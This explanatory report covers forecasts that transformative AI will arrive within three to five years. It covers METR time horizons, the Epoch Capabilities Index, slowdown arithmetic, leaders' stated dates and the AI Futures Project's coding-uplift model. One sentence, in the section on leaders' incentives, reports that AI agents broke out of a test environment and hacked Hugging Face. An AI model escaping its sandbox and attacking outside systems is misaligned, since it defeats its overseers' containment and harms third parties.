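# Forecasts of transformative AI within three to five years, and what could slow progress

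## What a short-timeline forecast says, and what counts as a slowdown

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability far above today's, usually one at which it could do most of the intellectual work that people now do. Several heads of AI companies, and some forecasters outside them, expect this within about two to five years. Most of these forecasts assume, explicitly or not, that nothing will slow progress. That assumption may well be wrong, because chip supplies could tighten, a war could break out, or governments or the companies themselves could decide to hold back. To judge how likely advanced AI is by, say, the end of 2029, one first has to establish exactly what the forecaster is predicting, then estimate how probable a slowdown is and how much delay it would cause.

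### Transformative AI, AGI and the narrower milestones

The broadest target is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters who want something measurable often use a tenfold acceleration in economic growth instead, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND.

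Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more common term, but it is less consistently defined. It usually means AI that matches humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, while OpenAI's charter defines it by performance on most economically valuable work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues split general intelligence into ten abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and in October 2025 gave GPT-5 a score of 57%. A few months later, a piece in *Nature* argued that the leading models were already AGI, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

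A change of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for when all human occupations would become fully automatable. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too, and the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as covering economic deployment as well as capability, which may explain part of the gap, though the survey's wording was "automatable", not "automated". Some of the gap is probably an effect of phrasing.

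The forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has largely given up the word AGI for this reason. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead defines milestones by the human staff that a company could do without:

- An **Automated Coder** is AI for which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, such an AI, running on 5% of the company's computing power, codes as productively as the human staff would with no AI at all.
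- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** is AI that can do all of a company's AI research and development, so that the company no longer needs its human researchers. Coding is not enough for this. It also takes what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. In the model, the AI's taste has to equal that of a human research staff in which everyone is as skilled as the company's best researcher.
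- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

Superintelligence lies further up again. Its lead over the best humans is twice the lead that the best humans have over the median professional.

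Coding and research come first on this ladder because of a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. One of the main disputes in the field is whether this loop could keep accelerating through better algorithms alone, with no additional hardware, which would be a software-only singularity. Forecasters combine hardware and algorithms into a single measure called effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Ten times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient counts as thirty times the effective compute. To judge how far the loop has already started, forecasters estimate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 2x means that engineers work twice as fast.

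### Median and mode

Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years, so summarizing a forecast as a single date can be misleading unless the summary specifies whether the date is the median or the mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, and the mode is the single most likely date. In AI forecasts the mode usually comes before the median, because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could take decades, which skews the distribution toward later dates.

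Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and is a leading figure among those who expect advanced AI soon. In the distribution for TED-AI that Forethought reproduced in early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. A headline that Kokotajlo "predicts 2028" would match his most likely year, even though he considered a later arrival nearly three times as likely as arrival by then. Ord adds that most people hear a named year as a deadline and may complain after it passes that nothing has happened.

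### How forecasters measure progress

Two measures turn up again and again in the arguments over short timelines. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in 2025. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. One way to write such a curve is

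P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the time a human needs, β sets how steeply success falls off, and H is the 50% time horizon: when t equals H, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter. With β = 1, to take an easy number, an AI with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two.

The two hours in a "two-hour horizon" is how long the tasks take a person, and the AI typically works several times faster. The AI's even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that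 the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently, it has doubled closer to every four months.

The main limitation is that METR's original tasks were self-contained and had results a program could check, while most paid work is messier. When METR extended the suite in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks, it also asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Horizons also differ between fields, and METR (2026) put those for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. So a one-day horizon in coding is weak evidence about other work, such as running a sales team.

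The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, comes from the research group Epoch AI and covers more ground. It merges many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single scale. The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, such that the expected score is

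score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the table of results. A model gets a high rating if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark is rated hard if capable models do badly on it. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

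A model's ECI is based on test results, and developers can tune their models to do well on tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's daily work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Three kinds of slowdown

A slowdown event is anything that makes AI capabilities grow markedly slower than their recent trend. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put that trend at about 15 ECI points a year, so a year or two at half that rate would clearly qualify. How much delay a slowdown causes depends on when it starts. A milestone 30 points away takes two years to reach at 15 points a year and four years at half that rate, a delay of two years. If the same slowdown begins when only 10 points remain, the delay is eight months.

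Some slowdowns build up gradually, as when growth in computing power runs into limits on chip production, investment, energy or the supply of skilled researchers. These limits slow progress over several years, and forecasters can often see them coming and include them in a model. External shocks are sudden. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) excludes several of them, including a pandemic, a nuclear war, a solar flare and a serious break in supply chains. Forecasters can estimate the yearly risk of such a shock but can hardly predict its date. The paper also excludes deliberate restraint by governments or AI companies. Restraint is a decision, so people can reverse it, and it may become more likely as AI becomes more alarming.

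Some real cases will fit more than one category. A war over Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chip production is located, would be a shock at first and then cause a shortage of computing power for years. It makes sense to classify such a case by its trigger, because a forecaster has to estimate the probability of that trigger.

It is easy to count the same delay twice when adjusting a forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic's condition excludes wars and regulation but not the gradual tightening of resources, and the AI Futures Project's later model already includes slowing growth in computing power. Someone who takes a date from that model and moves it later because chips will be scarcer is double counting part of the delay. A technical plateau, in which current methods stop yielding improvements, also belongs inside the forecast for a world where nothing interferes, because it needs no outside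 event.

Slower capability growth is also easily confused with slower adoption. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably changes productivity or jobs. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 can both be right. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity gains across the sector took another two to four decades. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), but widespread use doesn't mean that firms have reorganised around the product. Slow adoption is therefore not a slowdown event in itself, though it can lead to one if disappointing revenue causes investors to stop paying for larger computing clusters.

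### From a conditional forecast to an unconditional one

A conditional forecast holds only if a stated condition is met. The AI Futures Project, for example, now forecasts on the assumption that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions to governments, because officials can't tell from an unconditional probability whether a given policy would change it. But a forecast that assumes the fastest feasible progress overstates the chance that transformative AI will arrive by a given date, unless a slowdown is impossible or would not delay arrival past that date.

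The conversion takes three numbers. Let s be the chance of a slowdown. Then

P(milestone) = (1 − s) × P(milestone without a slowdown) + s × P(milestone with one)

To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose the chance of reaching a milestone by the end of 2029 is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50, or 50%. Including the possible slowdown moves the median date from some time before the end of 2029 to the end of 2029.

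The table varies the chance of a slowdown. Its last column replaces the severe slowdown with a mild one, which leaves a 50% chance of reaching the milestone in time.

| Chance of a slowdown | Overall chance, severe slowdown | Overall chance, mild slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 59% |
| 25% | 50% | 57.5% |
| 50% | 40% | 55% |
| 75% | 30% | 52.5% |

Each ten-point increase in the risk of a slowdown lowers the forecast probability by four points if the slowdown is severe, but by only one point if it is mild. For a mild slowdown, the difference between a 25% and a 50% risk is therefore just 2.5 points in the forecast. The likelihood of a slowdown matters in proportion to how much the slowdown would reduce the chance of transformative AI by the date in question.

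The value of s should cover only slowdowns that begin early enough to matter, because a war in 2029 cannot delay a milestone that AI reached in 2028. Yearly risks also add up, so a 9% risk each year comes to about 25% over three years.

The 60% may also be too high. Forecasters usually arrive at such a figure by imagining that nobody interferes, but the formula requires the share of futures without a slowdown in which the milestone arrives. If fast progress provokes governments to step in, the futures in which they never do will include a disproportionate number where progress was slow anyway, and the right figure will be somewhat below 60%.

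### Informal predictions

A prediction is informal when it gives no probability, has no rule for deciding whether it came true, or uses loosely defined terms. In "AGI could arrive within a few years", for example, "could" fits any probability above zero, "a few years" sets no deadline, and "AGI" may mean anything from the ability to do most paid work to the whole range of human expertise. Many public statements about AI timelines have all three problems. We can still learn something from them about what the speaker believes, but nobody can score them fairly afterwards.

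Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can plan sensibly around it, but once they walk into the mist they cannot agree on when they entered. Loose definitions of AGI do little harm while it is far off, but they do the most harm when people need to check whether it has arrived.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where many people post probabilities, set concrete, verifiable criteria in advance for settling each question. These criteria describe something narrower than most people mean by AGI, and therefore easier to achieve. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' forecast dates earlier than those from expert surveys with broader definitions.

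## The industry leaders' case for two to five years

The best-known forecasts of advanced AI within two to five years come from the people building it. Most of these forecasts are informal, and each speaker has a different kind of AI in mind. The dates given in five prominent forecasts have not yet passed.

### The forecasts still open

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

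Amodei's dates have slipped a little. In 2024 his hunch was that powerful AI would arrive in 2026 or perhaps 2027. In February 2026, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave roughly even odds that it would arrive in one to three years. That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he made the forecast conditional, saying powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more computing power) hold for another year or two.

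Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 livestream that it was plausible the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The wording has since changed. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in June that by March 2028 AI "may" be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) treated this as a retreat from full autonomy.

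Three months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the intern goal by its own measurements, and again gave March 2028 as the date for an automated AI researcher. Fortune (2026) described the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. The June version, in which AI does a significant fraction of the research, is far easier to meet. On a loose reading, it may already have been met, since OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August.

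Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast more than any of the others. In December 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years and thought it would take one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as RTVI reported in *В Google предсказали появление сверхразумного ИИ в ближайшие 10 лет*. He repeated the range at Davos in January, using a very strict definition under which AGI would need physical skill and every human cognitive ability, including those that let Einstein develop general relativity and Picasso found a new style. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) contrasted those remarks with a talk at Stanford, shortly after Google's May developer conference, in which Hassabis said "2030 plus or minus a year". By October his forecast was two to three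 years, and he told the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine, "I'm updating nearer and nearer," according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

The midpoint of Hassabis's AGI forecast moved from mid-2033 to early 2029 in ten months. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) warns that outlets disagree about some of the figures in between. Earlier in 2026, the magazine reported his estimate as three to five years, which is roughly consistent with the Stanford remark.

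Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress in autonomous agents. An easier target may also explain some of it, because the October reports describe human-level cognition and omit the physical skill Hassabis required in January. His proposed test is still hard. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Marcus accepts Hassabis's January definition and, by that standard, expects no AGI this decade.

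Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has hardly changed his forecast in fifteen years. In 2011 he wrote on his blog that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, provided that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war", according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023). In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that forecast and thought it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, CNA reported in *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

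Legg's date is for "minimal" AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He would accept that it had arrived if it passed a broad set of human tests and teams with full access to it then spent months looking for a weak point without finding one. Full AGI, which could also produce new scientific theories and symphonies, would follow three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Hassabis's definition is much closer to full AGI. If minimal AGI came in 2028, Legg's timetable would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034, so the two founders' forecasts are several years apart even though headlines give 2028 for both.

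Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, has the earliest deadline. On 31 August 2026 he predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would outdo people at every digital task, any that "doesn't require shaping atoms". *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes this next to a similar forecast for 2025, which failed. Three weeks later Musk gave the end of 2027 or 2028 as his date for AI surpassing people in all fields, according to *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026).

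On 22 November, Musk declared that superintelligence was already here. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he was responding to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge and Claude. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. That objection doesn't apply to Musk's August forecast, which excluded the physical world, but a single proof doesn't show superhuman skill at everything digital either.

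TED-AI is the AI Futures Project's term for AI that equals the best human specialists at nearly all cognitive work. The last column uses it as a rough yardstick for comparing the targets, and each comparison is a judgement.

| Forecaster | Target | Expected | Odds given | Compared with TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Powerful AI | Early 2027 to early 2029 | About even | Similar or harder |
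| Altman | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | "Plausible" | Easier: one profession |
| Hassabis | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None | Harder: Einstein's level |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | By 2028 | 50% | Easier: typical human level |
| Musk | Superhuman at anything digital | By end of 2027 | None | Harder |

### From scaling to self-improvement

Amodei has given the fullest version of the argument behind these dates. He told Patel that he has held the same view since 2017, when he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In this view, clever techniques matter little compared with the amount of computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and enough numerical stability for training to run smoothly.

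Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, was the first big confirmation. The breadth of the training text turned out to be important. OpenAI's 2018 model, GPT-1, learned from a narrow range of fiction, and what it learned transferred poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages. Amodei recalls giving a model of that period a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, doing a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it.

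Companies now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Amodei sees the same regularity here. Performance on mathematics contests, and on a wide range of other tasks, rises with the logarithm of the amount of training, roughly

score = a + b × log₁₀(T)

where T is the amount of training. Going from 1 unit to 10 adds b points, and going from 10 to 100 adds the same b points again. Steady improvement therefore needs training to keep multiplying, and the argument quietly assumes that someone will go on paying for it. Amodei expects breadth to help again, as companies move from contest problems to code and then to many other kinds of work.

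Amodei then extrapolates from what he describes as fairly even progress, from the level of a bright high-school student to that of a college student and then into doctoral and professional work. In early 2023, models struggled with primary-school arithmetic. He wrote in January that if the trend continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, but he added that the trend is not certain to continue.

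Patel objected that models read trillions of words in training, far more than any person, which suggests that they lack some basic human ability to learn. Amodei agreed that this is a puzzle but guessed that it doesn't matter. A newborn's brain already has structure from evolution, while a model starts from random numbers, so training has to supply some of that structure too. A trained model can also learn from the text in its prompt, and a million tokens (word fragments) would take a person days or weeks to read.

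Patel replied that his video editors become valuable by learning his tastes over six months, and that no model can do that yet. Amodei thinks there is a good chance that models will be able to learn this way within a year or two, and that AI could earn trillions of dollars without this ability. Hassabis, by contrast, counts continuous learning among the problems researchers must solve before AGI.

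Coding comes first because a computer can check a program by running tests, which gives reinforcement learning a reliable reward. The existing code also contains much of what a new employee would need months to absorb. Amodei considers AI writing 90% of the lines of code a weak milestone, which he says Anthropic had reached by February. AI doing all of today's software engineering tasks, including design documents, testing and setting up computing clusters, would be a far bigger change, which he expected within one or two years.

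The last step is AI that speeds up AI research. In February Amodei put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months before. At 20%, a company does twelve months' work in ten. He expects the figure to snowball, subject to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far one bottleneck limits the whole. If a share p of the work goes k times as fast, the total speed-up is

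1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose coding takes up 30% of a research project. Doubling its speed makes the whole project about 18% faster, and even instant coding would make it only 43% faster. To go beyond that, AI also has to take over choosing experiments and reading results.

OpenAI's September figures show that its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. The number of experiments per researcher had reached a record, although the available computing power had grown too. But high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and over half of the tasks they completed that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these usage figures, partly because computing power is limited. Altman and Pachocki nevertheless believe that AI doing AI research will set the pace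 of progress within a few years, and Amodei has said since September that the acceleration is under way.

Most of the difference between forecasts of "a few years" and "one or two" comes from this last step, self-acceleration. The evidence for it goes back only months and comes largely from the companies' own measurements, whereas years of data support the scaling trends.

### Amodei's 90 percent

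Patel asked Amodei what made him think that AGI was one year away and not ten. His answer is useful because it attaches numbers to particular ways of being wrong. He put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years, so by early 2036, at 90%. About 5% went to shocks that would delay it for a decade. His examples were turmoil inside several AI companies at once and an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles destroy the chip factories. Another 5% or so went to the possibility that AI never fully masters tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. (If the risks are independent, 0.95 × 0.95 gives 90.25%, so multiplying them instead of adding changes almost nothing.)

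He gave these figures informally, and later in the interview he put the probability for the same ten years at 95% or even 99%. He called his shorter estimate, of one to two years or perhaps three, a hunch and "more like a 50/50 thing".

If the chance is about 50% by early 2029 and 90% by early 2036, that leaves 40% for the seven years between and 10% for later or never. Amodei's two risks account only for the final 10%. He didn't break down the 40%, which covers most of the disagreement about the next few years. It has to include technical problems that take longer to solve than he hopes and any slowdown that delays progress by a few years instead of ten.

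His 5% is therefore not the probability of a slowdown. If a war over Taiwan delayed powerful AI from 2028 to 2032, his ten-year forecast would still be right, but his three-year forecast would be wrong. The odds for 2029 depend on the chance of a much milder disruption, which is surely higher than 5%.

Amodei's allowance for hard-to-check tasks also looks more defensible over ten years than over three. He is almost sure that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to the rest, because he already sees it happening. But they still carry over unevenly, since the models failed to design useful evaluations for METR. If the hard-to-check tasks lagged, AI could do nearly all coding and much of mathematics but still fall short of Amodei's own definition.

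### Capability first, revenue later

Amodei separates the date when powerful AI exists from the date when it changes the economy. He describes AI's capability and its spread through business as two fast exponentials, with the spread trailing behind. Large companies have to get a new tool through legal review and security checks and then explain it to thousands of staff. Patel called this reasoning "cope", a comforting excuse. He argued that an AI should be easier to bring in than a new employee because it can read all of a company's files in minutes, and firms hire people all the time. Amodei answered that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast". He also denied using slow adoption to explain away weak models, saying that if a country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it.

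The distinction explains why Anthropic was spending somewhat less on computing than some competitors, even though Amodei's forecast of a country of geniuses by 2028 would presumably justify buying every chip available. Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. On that trend it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order them before it knows what its revenue will be. If it committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and took in $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

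He thinks trillions of dollars in revenue could arrive a year or two after powerful AI, or at a stretch five years after. Adding that delay to his forecast of one to three years for powerful AI puts large economic effects between 2028 and 2034. That range is the better one to use for transformative AI, which by definition has to change the economy.

### What the leaders stand to gain

The obvious objection to these forecasts is that the people making them profit when others believe them. Investors will pay more for a company that may be two years from automating intellectual work, talented researchers will want to join it, and governments will want its chief executive's advice. Even frightening forecasts can help the company. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", and that the company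 floated a slowdown in AI development days after filing to go public. When the shares began trading in November, Amodei's stake was worth more than $21 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's "Weird" Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), which cited the *Wall Street Journal*.

Hassabis acknowledged, according to Tom's Guide, that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. That motive is respectable, but it still gives him a reason to favour the early end of his range.

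The leaders know things that outsiders don't. They see models months before release and have records of how much their own staff rely on AI. Amodei cites both the past five years inside Anthropic and the models due in the next few months as reasons for his confidence. This knowledge is most useful for forecasting the next six months to a year, and much less useful for forecasting 2029. It also hasn't produced consistent forecasts. Hassabis had inside knowledge both in December 2025, when he said five to ten years, and in October 2026, when he said two to three. There is also a selection effect, even if the leaders are honest, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to found AI companies. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen at random.

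Legg's early forecast is the best evidence against the charge that commercial interest produced the dates. In 2011 he chose 2028, when DeepMind was a start-up about a year old and nobody was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. He chose that date because he expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, an idea he took from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

Actions that cost money are harder to dismiss than words, but they aren't necessarily evidence for a forecast. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, have each pledged to give away 80% of their founding shares, which weakens the personal motive, though each would still keep about $4 billion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. In March he confronted the Pentagon over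 some military uses of Claude. The Standard's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) says he did so "at the risk of losing everything", but also quotes people who think he exploits public fear. The dispute is evidence that he acts on principle, but almost no evidence of whether he really expects powerful AI by 2029.

OpenAI's conduct bears more directly on the forecasts. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Few companies would stop their most valuable work over a danger they didn't believe in. But OpenAI gave up less than it might appear. When it put further restrictions on its Astra model in August, other models took up about 85% of the computing power that Astra lost.

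The calls for a slowdown are stronger evidence of sincerity, since a company that only wanted to sell would be unlikely to ask for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged the industry to slow down. Altman agreed and Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But the same article reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. A slowdown that binds every competitor hurts each of them much less than slowing down alone would, and it can protect whoever is ahead.

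So the leaders probably believe roughly what they say, with some bias toward early dates. But acting on those beliefs could make their forecasts wrong. In November Amodei called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process that makes his dates so short. If he succeeds, powerful AI will probably arrive later than he has predicted.

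## The case from trend models: the AI Futures Project

Amodei calls his estimate of one to three years a hunch. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gets similar dates from a computer model. Readers who disagree with an assumption can change it on the group's website and see how much the date moves. The group's own forecasts have moved by years since it published the scenario in April 2025.

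When "AI 2027" was published, its authors' median forecasts for the events in the scenario were later than 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo reminded a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog that his median had been 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's had been in the early 2030s.

### From a trend to a date

The group rebuilt its model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides progress toward superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI takes over the coding. In the second, it acquires enough research taste to replace the human researchers, and in the third, it improves itself. The program simulates this many times, drawing each uncertain number from a range that the forecaster chose, and produces a spread of dates. Only some of the numbers are based on data, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

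Each forecaster then adjusts the result by judgement. In December Kokotajlo added a year. Lifland added about a year and a half, mainly to allow for undiscovered flaws in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

The date of the Automated Coder depends heavily on how much effective compute such an AI needs, which nobody can observe. The group estimates this amount by choosing a measure that rises with AI capability, guessing what value it will have when a company no longer needs human coders, and extending the trend to that value.

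The group initially used METR's time horizon, but it is unclear how long a horizon is needed. Kokotajlo originally required an 80% horizon of three years, then cut this to one year in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Lifland required about 125 years. Getting from one year to 125 takes seven doublings, or more than two years at four months each.

The shape of the curve matters even more. In exponential growth every doubling takes equally long. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect superexponential growth, in which each doubling comes sooner than the last. Suppose the next one takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. Then even infinitely many doublings fit into

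4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The AI Futures Project argues that AI will one day beat people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some date, which an exponential curve never does.

In August 2026 the group added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift. The leading AI developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about tenfold a year, though the group expected this to slow and used a median of fivefold to sevenfold. Because the model ties revenue to capability rather than to time, a slump in data-centre building would lower the revenue forecast too. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers, and the method still requires a guess at how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in.

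In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer the coding uplift method because the uplift implied by an Automated Coder is much clearer than the implied time horizon or revenue. Uplift growth should also be closer to exponential, so the dispute over superexponential growth affects the forecast less. Kokotajlo had wanted to use this method since December but lacked the data. Time horizon is still easier to measure than uplift.

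### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1x means that AI gives engineers no help at all, so the simple version of the method extrapolates the gain, which is uplift minus 1. If U is today's uplift, U* the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and d the number of months in which the gain doubles, then

months to go = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. The gain, which is the uplift minus one, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

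The table changes one number at a time.

| Uplift now | Gain doubles every | Uplift needed | Months to go | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 34 | June 2029 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

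The doubling time affects the date most, moving it by a year and a half between 3.5 and 8 months. Raising the requirement to 32x, the median in the full model, delays the date by less than four months, because the gain grows by that much in under one doubling. This low sensitivity to the requirement is an advantage over using the time horizon, for which Kokotajlo's and Lifland's requirements differ by more than a factor of 100.

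The starting value of 2x is a compromise. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026, the average was 4x.

The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x thus grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model behind the later figure, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo raised it to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

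People are poor judges of their own uplift. In METR's trial in early 2025, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The AI Futures Project replies that a steady bias doesn't affect the doubling time. If engineers always report twice the true gain, the reported gain still doubles at the same rate as the true one, and only the starting value is wrong. This is a fair answer, but the two surveys aren't quite comparable. The 1.25x figure was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x was a geometric mean. Some of the twelvefold growth may therefore come from changes in who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers.

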